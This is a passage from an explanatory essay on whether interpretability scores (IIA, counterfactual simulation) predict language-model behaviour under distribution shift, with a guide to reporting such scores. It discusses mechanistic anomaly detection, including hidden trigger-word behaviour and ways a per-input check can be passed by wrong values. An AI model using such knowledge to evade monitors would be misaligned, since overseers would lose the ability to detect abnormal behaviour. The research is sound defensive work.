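No theorem extends a score of 0.85 to inputs that the test could not have drawn, so the remaining evidence comes from changing the inputs and measuring the model's behaviour. In the most direct experiment, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the mechanism a language model uses on familiar inputs helps to predict when it will go wrong on unfamiliar ones.

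### Five tasks and ten shifts

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Two of the five tasks can be solved with a short procedure. In one, the model gives the name that occurs only once in a sentence, and in the other it decides whether a price lies between two limits. Two more tasks require stored knowledge, either to name the country a city is in or to answer a multiple-choice exam question. The last task instructs the model to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books. The model succeeds if it reveals nothing when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

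For each task, the researchers shifted the inputs in two ways that shouldn't matter. For example, they changed the currency symbol in the price task and put the names in Chinese in the name task. They also gave the exam questions a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A", after removing the questions for which that was true.

Accuracy fell every time, because the researchers had looked for shifts that would lower it. The smallest fall was from 97% to 96%, for longer Harry Potter passages. The largest was from 98% to 71%, when the researchers rephrased the name task as a short story followed by a question about who receives the object.

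An algorithm that always picks the right name therefore predicts 98% of the model's answers to the original prompts but only 71% of its answers to the rephrased ones. An interchange score measured on the original prompts does not change when the prompts are rephrased, so nobody could have inferred the drop from it.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues propose two ways to judge a new answer from the model's activations. Counterfactual simulation has four steps.

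1. Using inputs that the model answers correctly, the researchers run DAS to find an alignment for a variable of an algorithm from earlier research. In the name task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence.
2. They run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the activations in the aligned part.
3. They copy those activations into runs on k other inputs, all of which the model is known to answer correctly.
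4. They work out what the algorithm would answer for each of the k inputs after this swap, and count how often the model gives that answer.

Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name in its sentence. If the researchers copy its position variable into a run on a sentence that introduces Sara and then Tom, the model should answer "Tom", whichever name that sentence would normally call for. For a new input x and bases b₁ to bₖ, the score is

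$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[N_x(b_i)=A_x(b_i)\big].$$

This is the formula for IIA with a single source, except that the researchers may infer the variable's value from the model's own answer to x instead of working it out from x. An IIA of 0.85 is an average over swaps, whereas counterfactual simulation scores each new input separately.

The method assumes that a model which reliably gets a task right does so systematically. If the model still uses the same procedure on a new input, the aligned part should hold a clear value, and inserting that value into other runs should steer them whatever else they contain. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. When the algorithm has several variables, the researchers check each one separately. In the price task, this suggested that when the price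 is below the lower limit, the model may answer no without checking the upper one.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the aligned part. They train it only on inputs that the model answers correctly, which helps when wrong answers are rare. The score for a new input is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. It is low if the activations lie between the regions for two values, and can also be low if they lie far from all the regions.

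### Results on the shifted inputs

The researchers built every test set from equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without this balance, always guessing "right" would be correct 97% of the time on the original Harry Potter prompts. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

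They compared their methods with two older kinds of method. A confidence score is the probability the model gives to its own answer. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, with no hypothesis about what those activations do. The table covers six of the ten shifts and gives the best version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation for each. The probe uses activations at the last token of the prompt.

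| Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence score (AUC) | Correctness probe (AUC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City prompts in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
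| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The margin depended heavily on the task. With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, while the confidence score got the order wrong for nearly a quarter of the right-wrong pairs. With the misleading exam option, it was only slightly better than confidence, and with longer Harry Potter passages it was worse. Huang and colleagues note that the exam questions range from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does.

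The price task shows that a method's performance on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to its performance on shifted ones. On the original prompts, the correctness probe had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the currency symbol changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned to recognise a feature that accompanied correct answers only in the original format.

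Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation. It reached 0.870 when the researchers added typing errors to the price task, but only 0.611 with Chinese names. Reliable prediction therefore depends on how a method uses a variable as well as on knowing where the variable is stored.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation also grew with the size of the shift. In the city task, the researchers started the prompt with two worked examples, both using cities from one country. Examples from Vietnam hardly affected the model, which still got 89% right. The best confidence score and counterfactual simulation had almost identical AUCs there, at 0.933 and 0.932. Examples from Suriname lowered accuracy to 72%, and the confidence score's AUC fell to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

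How useful the scores are as a warning depends partly on how common errors are, which AUC doesn't measure. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold flags half of the errors on the currency shift. At an AUC of 0.856, it also flags about 7% of right answers. In a balanced test of 1,000 answers, where half are wrong, it would flag 250 errors and 33 right answers. At the model's actual accuracy of 91%, it would flag 45 errors and 60 right answers.

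### What kind of prediction this is

Counterfactual simulation begins by running the model on the new input, so its users already have the model's output and are judging whether to believe it. This is valuable when nobody knows the right answer, but an outside party who has only an algorithm and a score wants to know what the model will do before running it. They also can't use the method without access to the activations. Value probing comes closer to meeting their needs, since it requires activations only up to the aligned layer and can give a warning before the model has answered.

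Neither method predicts which mistake the model will make. The name task has only two plausible answers, so knowing that the model is wrong almost determines its output. But the city task's dataset has 158 countries, so a low score leaves 157 possible wrong answers.

The shifts were also mild in that the procedure for solving each task stayed the same. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to that procedure, not to the model's training data, which they couldn't inspect. They also removed outputs that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, less than 10% of the total. The results don't cover inputs on which the model misunderstands the task, or problems that need a different procedure.

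### Whether a higher IIA means better predictions

The same study comes closest to directly testing whether an alignment's IIA indicates how well it predicts behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared the IIA of different alignments with the AUC each achieved in counterfactual simulation. Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but as IIA approached 1, further increases brought no gain in AUC.

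Some alignments in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it gives the right answer. For example, if a model always reads a price correctly but sometimes gets the comparison wrong, swapping the price would work well, yet detecting the price in the model wouldn't help predict its errors. When two alignments have a similar IIA, the researchers recommend preferring the one with the higher AUC.

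This modestly supports taking 0.85 more seriously than 0.60, but it doesn't show how much more. The comparison was between alignments within one model, while an outside party is more likely to compare scores from different models and tasks. It also used unshifted inputs. It is still an open question whether IIA on familiar inputs is related to predictive success on shifted ones.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to a model that judges whether computer programs are correct. It inserts the activations from each program into the model's runs on 16 fixed base inputs. One score measures how strongly the inserted activations push the model's verdicts on the base inputs towards "yes", and is used to predict whether the program is correct. Another measures how consistently those verdicts match the model's original verdict on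 the program, and is used to predict whether that original verdict is correct. The paper notes that IIA measures whether the aligned part controls the verdict, not how well the verdict predicts correctness. A model could have a perfect IIA for the verdict and still misjudge half of the programs.

### Alignments tested on changed prompts

Other experiments keep an alignment fixed and measure its IIA on new kinds of prompt. An early example is *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a version of the price task. A typical prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. The paper used a form of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

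Their main algorithm has two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. The table gives the highest IIA at any layer and position.

| Test of the two-variable algorithm | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 85% | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant text added in front | 84% | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 0.83 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | 100% | 0.88 |
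| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | 0% | 0.71 |

In a separate test, they trained an alignment for only the lower limit on prompts whose limits were always 5.49 and 8.49 dollars. It scored 0.94 on those prompts and 0.95 on prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, so the alignment captured something more general than a comparison with one particular number.

These checks also exposed an alignment that had arisen by chance. The search reached an IIA of up to 0.69 in a copy of the model with random weights, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 0.66. That alignment's IIA fell to zero on every changed prompt, much as the random Pythia models' scores collapsed on new names.

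The last row of the table matters most for prediction because it gives IIA on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. The algorithm always gives the right answer, so it predicts none of Alpaca's ordinary outputs on these inputs, yet it correctly predicts the output after up to 71% of swaps. Random directions scored about 50% on the original prompts, so the effect is real but not large. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly miss the right output. If so, a mechanism can carry over to a group of inputs where the algorithm predicts none of the ordinary outputs.

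The researchers also limited the prompts to those with a gap of 2.50 to 7.50 dollars between the limits, because Alpaca made errors outside that range. The transfer tests therefore left out the kind of shift that was already known to cause errors.

### Pronouns and new words

More recent tests have produced less uniform results. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose pronouns for a person already mentioned. In one example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model must fill in the technician's pronoun in the final sentence. It could recall "they", repeat the more recent "she", or fall back on "he", the stereotypical pronoun for the job.

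The researchers learned an alignment for each of these mechanisms, froze it, and tested it on three sets of sentences that differ in which mechanisms point to the same pronoun. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the alignment for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on one set, 0.12 on another and 0.00 on the third. The researchers designed the sets to tell the mechanisms apart, so they wanted some of this variation. But the sentences look much alike, so a reader given only one of the three scores could be misled about how the alignment performs on the other sets.

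A formula that combines all three mechanisms came much closer to the models' behaviour. Across ten models, the similarity between its predicted probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" and the measured ones ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of behaviour, but the figure measures how similar the probabilities are, not how often the formula predicts the model's answer correctly. If a formula gives two pronouns 55% and 45% and the model gives them 45% and 55%, the similarity is about 0.99, but the formula predicts the wrong answer.

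An alignment can also carry over to words added to the vocabulary after researchers found it. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) first used DAS on real nouns to find a single direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural in two small Qwen3-VL models, which accept text and images. They then added a made-up noun and its plural to the vocabulary and trained only the entries for these two words. In one condition, the captions were identical for both words, so the model could learn which was plural only from pictures of one or several creatures.

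Swapping along the old direction still affected the verb after the new nouns. The effect didn't differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. This is good evidence that the direction represents grammatical number in general rather than a list of familiar words.

However, Studdiford and Misra measured the change in the odds between two verbs, not IIA. The odds can change a lot without changing the model's preferred answer, as in the dispute over GPT-2's MLP direction, so a positive average change on new words is compatible with a wide range of IIA values.

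### A carry that the search couldn't find

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a representation of the carried one in multi-digit addition in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3, at an early and a late stage of post-training. Both versions wrote out their working. Dalton trained DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems and selected the best layer, position and random seed on 256 other pairs. A swap counted as a success only if it changed the right digit in the right way and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

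On 64 held-out pairs, the swap succeeded once in the early version (1.6%) and eight times in the late one (12.5%). Success rates were similarly low on the pairs used for selection, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search failed to find a working alignment at all, rather than finding one that failed on new problems. It failed even though it used about half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. A variable can therefore be partly readable in a place where changing it doesn't control the answer.

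Swaps of the carry almost always failed, but the two versions were still good at addition. In a separate set of 100 problems with two or four digits, they ended with the right answer 90 and 97 times, and someone could have predicted those outputs by adding the numbers. Dalton cautions that the model may store the carry in a way that DAS can't capture, or across more places than one swap can reach.

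### When the better score belongs to the worse explanation

Researchers also use scores to choose between explanations, which assumes that the higher-scoring one will better describe behaviour on new inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They ran four automated search methods on four language-model tasks and compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness (how closely its output probabilities match the full model's) on 100 prompts, and how often it gave the same answer as the model, mistakes included, on 100 different prompts. For one task, they replaced the second measure with a count of acceptable answers.

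When activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The gap in those pairs was usually small. On average, the circuit with the higher score matched 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer answers, which is one or two prompts in a test of 100, and some of those differences could be chance. The gap was larger when the faithfulness test replaced the outside activations with zeros. For one search method, the circuit with the higher score then did worse in 42.9% of pairs, by an average of 11.75 points.

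Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to replacing the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit can score well on faithfulness because it happens to work with the substitutes. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse one still scored higher on new prompts, and restored some of the original signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of the pairs.

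This distortion doesn't arise in an IIA test, because the rest of the network keeps running. The study's new prompts were also of the same kind as the old ones. The results are still relevant to interpreting scores, because even without a shift, a circuit that scored better on one set of prompts sometimes predicted behaviour on the next set less well. Similarly, some early-layer alignments had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly.

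### Checking each new input

Instead of relying on an average, a user can test the explanation again on each new input. Erik describes this as mechanistic anomaly detection in an Alignment Forum post that compares ways of testing explanations. The user learns an explanation of a model on a reference set of normal inputs, then checks whether it is still correct on each new one. If the check fails, the user treats the input as abnormal and doesn't rely on the explanation. Counterfactual simulation can serve as this check.

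A rough calculation shows how much such a check could improve the algorithm's predictions. Suppose again that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user sets the threshold halfway between their centres. With Chinese names, the model answers 830 of 1,000 prompts correctly. At an AUC of 0.997, about 808 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass the check. The algorithm's predictions are correct for 99.5% of the inputs that pass, compared with 83% without the check, but the user discards the other 188 prompts.

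The result is weaker for the misleading exam option. The model answers 550 of 1,000 questions correctly, and at an AUC of 0.810 about 403 right answers and 120 wrong ones pass. This filtering raises the share of right answers from 55% to 77% but rejects nearly half of the questions. The known mechanism also doesn't identify the correct option, so it can't supply the prediction by itself.

Both calculations assume that the user knows where to set the threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a shift lowered every score by the same amount. A threshold chosen on familiar inputs could then reject most of the right answers. Huang and colleagues report AUCs, not error rates at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how well a threshold set in advance would work.

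An input can also pass the check if it causes the model to store a clear but wrong value in the aligned part, because that value will steer the other runs as consistently as the right one would. The check would catch this only if the user already knew the right value. An ordinary input can also fail the check, because a swap can create activations that no ordinary run produces. The classifiers that sort inputs into well-explained and poorly explained buckets avoid the extra swaps, but they learn only from failures in the original sample.

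It is also hard to decide how accurate the explanation should be. Erik points out that a very strict test could force it to include the abnormal mechanism that the check is supposed to detect. Suppose a model adds numbers normally but outputs zero whenever the prompt contains a certain rare word. An explanation that describes only the addition fails on such a prompt, so the check flags the prompt. An explanation that also includes the rule about the rare word agrees with the model on every prompt, so the check flags nothing. The second explanation is better for predicting outputs, but the first is better for detecting unusual behaviour, provided that someone runs the check on every input.

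## What a report of the score should state

Only someone with access to the model can recheck an explanation on each new input. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes with the score, and each missing detail makes a particular mistake more likely.

| What to include | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The rule for drawing inputs and swaps, and any inputs removed beforehand | The score covers every input for the task, including those the model gets wrong. |
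| The score of a swap that does nothing, and of the same search on an untrained copy | All of the 0.85 is evidence for the algorithm. |
| The type of alignment, its number of dimensions and how many alignments the researchers tried | The search could not have reached 0.85 unless the model used the algorithm. |
| The number of distinct inputs, and an interval | A test with many swaps must be precise. |
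| Ordinary agreement, split by whether the model was right | The algorithm predicts 85% of the model's outputs, mistakes included. |
| Results by subgroup | The algorithm is equally reliable on every input. |
| The worst cases found, and how hard the researchers looked | There are no bad failures, because nobody mentioned any. |
| Results on named shifts | The score also holds for kinds of input that the test left out. |

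Ordinary agreement matters most for prediction, and it can be far from IIA. In the pronoun experiments by Trinley and colleagues, one of the three mechanisms recalls the pronoun already used for a person. The researchers trained a separate alignment for this mechanism on each of their three sets of sentences. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the alignments scored 0.92, 0.96 and 0.93 on their own sets. An algorithm that always recalls this pronoun is always right, so it predicts the model's ordinary answer only when the model is right too. When the text also mentioned a second person, the model was right 43.2% of the time, with 90.5% for "he", 34.5% for "she" and 3.7% for "they". The paper gives these accuracies in an appendix, but someone who saw only the IIA might expect more than twice as many correct predictions.

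A report should also state what counted as a success. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how the same Qwen model picks the larger of two numbers, and counted a swap as successful if the first digit of the answer was right. In one swap of a whole state, the expected answer was 33 and the model answered 30, which passes this test. The paper also scored complete answers, and the results were very similar for the directions of interest.

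Subgroups are most useful when a reader can recognise them from the input alone, like the list positions in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. The worst case can be poor even when the average is excellent. In an experiment on pairs of models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), the average recovery, its measure of success, was between 99% and 108% for every random seed, but the weakest of the 500 runs recovered only 44%.

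### The 2026 checklist

Asiaee's paper on Certified Interventional Fidelity ends with a short checklist for reporting results of this kind.

1. State the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score being averaged.
2. Report a confidence sequence, not just a single figure.
3. If the sampling was adaptive, report the share of tests aimed at likely failures, and confirm that the average corrects for it.
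4. If the researchers scanned many components, correct for the number of comparisons or say that the intervals are optimistic because of the selection.

Asiaee also recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, such as weak and strong swaps, and giving uncorrected figures next to corrected ones so readers can see the effect of selection.

The checklist covers how well researchers have estimated the score, but it doesn't require a baseline, the type of alignment, ordinary agreement or results on shifted inputs. A report of the near-perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained from random networks could therefore satisfy all four items.

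For circuits, which researchers seldom publish with any measure of uncertainty, Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the circuit changes when researchers resample the data, how much it depends on their settings, and how it changes with the strength of the intervention. They recommend disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. For DAS, the equivalent is to repeat the whole search with other seeds, dimensions and kinds of swap.

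### What recent papers report

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full report in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Their algorithm has two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. The table compares their reporting with that of two other papers.

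| | Sasaki and colleagues | Hindupur and colleagues | Trinley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for evaluation | 1,000, held out | 400, held out | 20% of the data |
| Uncertainty in IIA | 95% intervals | Bars of one standard error | None in the IIA tables |
| Reference for the score | Chance level of 0.5, and three rival algorithms | A swap of the whole state | No chance level in the IIA tables |
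| Model's ordinary accuracy | By how close the two quantities are | On every pair of two-digit numbers | By pronoun and by whether a second person appears |

Sasaki and colleagues designed half of their swaps to change the answer, so chance is 0.5. They tried four subspace sizes and three random seeds. In layer 20 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores for the three seeds were 0.917, 0.935 and 0.955. In the main text, they don't report a score for an untrained copy or split IIA by how close the two quantities are.

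That split would be informative because the model's errors are concentrated in close comparisons. The algorithm always gives the correct answer when nobody intervenes, so it can't predict those errors. Sasaki and colleagues also fitted a regression to the model's preference between the two answers, using only which number is larger and which unit is larger. When the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, this regression explained 76% of the variation in the preference on held-out examples, while the exact difference between the quantities explained 2%. The regression would therefore be a better predictor of the model's mistakes than the algorithm, however high the algorithm's IIA.

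Hindupur and colleagues are unusually open about their filtering and failed fits. In a task with three numbers, they kept the 1,341 of 1,400 examples for which the model solved every version. They needed no filter for two-digit pairs, since the model answered all 8,010 correctly. An alignment trained on 16 examples scored 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on held-out ones, so they used 128 instead. For three-digit numbers, two starting points for the search produced alignments that scored 0.86 and 0.80. The standard error for 0.86 on 400 independent examples is only 0.017, so an error bar around that score would give readers little reason to expect 0.80 from another starting point.

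Trinley and colleagues chose the best layer for each mechanism by its IIA on the evaluation set, so the scores from that search are probably somewhat too high. In the study of carried digits, Dalton avoided this by choosing the alignment on separate tuning pairs, and reported the scores from both stages.

Recent papers also show how to report precision when trials are related. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives two intervals for success rates from 1.62 million trials. One treats the trials as the sample, and the other resamples the ten positions in the model that the trials came from. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, intervals are two to three times wider when they account for pairs that share a model, and the paper uses these wider intervals throughout.

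Practical guidance can be much looser. The online guide *A02 — Counterfactual DAS / Interchange Intervention Accuracy* says that an IIA above 0.9 means a circuit faithfully implements the variable, and its example commands use 40 prompts. If 37 of 40 independent swaps succeed, the score is 0.925, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. The guide does warn that IIA can't show that the alignment is unique or that the algorithm has the right variables.

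### An invented report, weak and full

The following reports, including all their figures, are invented. They describe a model that adds three numbers.

A weak report might read, "The model adds three numbers by first computing X + Y and then adding Z. The interchange intervention accuracy is 0.85."

A reader of this version may say two things about a new input such as 12 + 30 + 9:

- "The algorithm will predict the model's answer if the model gets the sum right."
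- "Nothing in the report tells us how likely that is."

The reader may not say:

- "There is an 85% chance that the model will answer 51." The 85% is a success rate for swaps.
- "The model will probably add 12 and 30 first." The report gives no baseline, rival algorithm or type of alignment, so the score could owe little to the algorithm.

The full version describes the same model and the same score.

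| Item | Invented report, full version |
|---|---|
| Inputs and swaps | Prompts of the form "X + Y + Z =", with each number drawn at random from 1 to 99 and no inputs removed. Each swap replaces X + Y, and succeeds if the model gives exactly the algorithm's total. |
| Score | 850 of 1,000 independent swaps succeeded (0.85, 95% interval 0.826 to 0.872). They used 2,000 distinct inputs, none of which appeared in the search. |
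| Baselines | A swap that does nothing scores 0.01. The same search on an untrained copy scored 0.02. An algorithm that adds Y and Z first scored 0.31. |
| Alignment | Linear, with 64 dimensions, and the best of 20 on separate tuning pairs. Three repeats of the whole search scored 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86. |
| Ordinary agreement | The algorithm predicted 4,800 of 5,000 new outputs (96%, 95% interval 95.4% to 96.5%). These were all 4,800 of the model's right answers and none of its 200 wrong ones. |
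| Subgroups | When X + Y was below 100 in the source, 95% of swaps succeeded. Otherwise 75% did. Ordinary agreement was 99% when X + Y was below 100 and 93% otherwise. |
| Worst cases | Researchers sorted the failures by each number and by X + Y. The worst group was X + Y = 100, where the algorithm predicted 76 of 200 new outputs (38%). Nobody tried to design inputs that would cause failures. |
| Shifts, 1,000 swaps and 1,000 ordinary runs each | With numbers written as words, 71% of swaps succeeded and ordinary agreement was 88%. With numbers from 100 to 999, the figures were 22% and 61%. Nobody tested longer sums, other languages or sums within a longer text. |

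A reader of the full version may say:

- "For new sums drawn in the same way, the algorithm will predict about 96% of the model's answers."
- "For a sum like 12 + 30 + 9, the better estimate is 99%, because 12 + 30 is below 100."
- "The algorithm is a poor guide to 40 + 60 + 7, because it predicted only 38% of answers to sums of that kind."
- "If the numbers are written as words, in the way the developer tested, the algorithm will predict about 88% of the answers."

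Even so, the reader may not say:

- "The algorithm tells us which wrong answer the model will give to 40 + 60 + 7." It predicted none of the model's 200 mistakes.
- "The model certainly adds 12 and 30 first." The swaps favour this order over the one tested rival, but they don't prove that the model uses it on every input.
- "The algorithm will predict at least 38% of answers for any group of sums." A more determined search might find a worse group.
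- "The algorithm will predict 96% of answers to sums of four numbers." The developer didn't test any.

### Uncertainty that an interval can't express

The interval from 0.826 to 0.872 covers the chance variation from drawing these 1,000 swaps rather than another 1,000 by the same rule. It doesn't include the variation between repeated searches, which the invented report lists separately. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) also reports the variation between training seeds separately from its intervals, which cover the limited number of test problems. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, states that its intervals don't cover other training runs or other ways of generating the task.

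The interval also doesn't cover kinds of input that the test left out. No observation would justify widening it to, say, 0.70 to 0.90 to account for them. It is more honest for the developer to state what wasn't tested, as in "Nobody has tested sums within a longer text, and these results don't apply to them."

A reader who knows how common untested kinds of input will be can add a conditional statement: "If at most one input in ten is of an untested kind, and the rest are like the tested ones, the algorithm will predict at least 86% of the outputs." The 86% is 0.9 × 0.96, counting every input of an untested kind as a failure. Because the statement includes the reader's assumption about how common those inputs are, others can substitute their own.

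An interval also can't show whether a different algorithm would fit just as well. More swaps will narrow the interval around an algorithm's score whether or not the algorithm is right. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability, which researchers can measure by repeating the search, from the possibility that several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

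Hindupur and colleagues found a problem of this sort at one place in the model, where the direction that DAS learned for the second number partly encoded which number was larger. They used a direction found by another method instead, and they warn that their other learned directions could also be shortcuts. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might explain the models' pronouns as well as their combination of three mechanisms does. Neither paper estimates the probability of these possibilities or has data that could be used to do so.

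Such a warning is more useful if it names the alternatives that researchers tested, because the reader then knows which comparison to ask for next. The invented report could add: "The swap results fit an algorithm that adds X and Y first better than one that adds Y and Z first. Nobody compared other algorithms, and one of them might fit equally well."

### The cost of full reporting

One objection is that all this takes too much computing and too much of the researchers' time, and some items do add a lot of work. In the invented example, the original search, three repeats and one search on an untrained copy make five complete searches instead of one. Each shift needs new prompts, and looking for worst cases has no obvious stopping point.

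Several of the most useful items take almost no extra work to report. Researchers already know which inputs they removed, how many alignments they tried and how many distinct inputs they used. Each swap already requires an unaltered run on the source to record its activations, so they can also measure ordinary agreement by letting that run finish and saving the answer. With 1,000 independent swaps and an agreement of 96%, the estimate is accurate to about 1.2 percentage points. Subgroup results need no new runs either if the researchers have kept the outcome of every swap.

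Betting intervals can also reduce the number of swaps needed. But the large reductions in Asiaee's experiments came from certifying explanations that scored well above the required threshold, so a developer with a score of 0.85 should expect a smaller reduction.

If a developer publishes the worst cases, an adversary learns which inputs to try. The developer could instead give the details to an auditor in confidence, and publish the failure rate and a description of the search.

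A minimal report would keep the items that cost little and state plainly which tests are missing:

> This invented example shows the minimum a report should state. The algorithm predicted 96% of the model's outputs on 1,000 sums of three random numbers from 1 to 99, with no sums removed. Of 1,000 independent swaps between 2,000 new inputs, 85% succeeded, compared with 1% for a swap that does nothing. The alignment was linear, had 64 dimensions, and scored best of 20 on other data. Nobody tested an untrained copy, other kinds of sum, or inputs chosen to cause failures.

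A reader could still use the 96% for similar sums, but would have no warning about 40 + 60 + 7. Reporting the subgroup results as well would show that agreement is lower when X + Y is 100 or more, and would require no more runs of the model.
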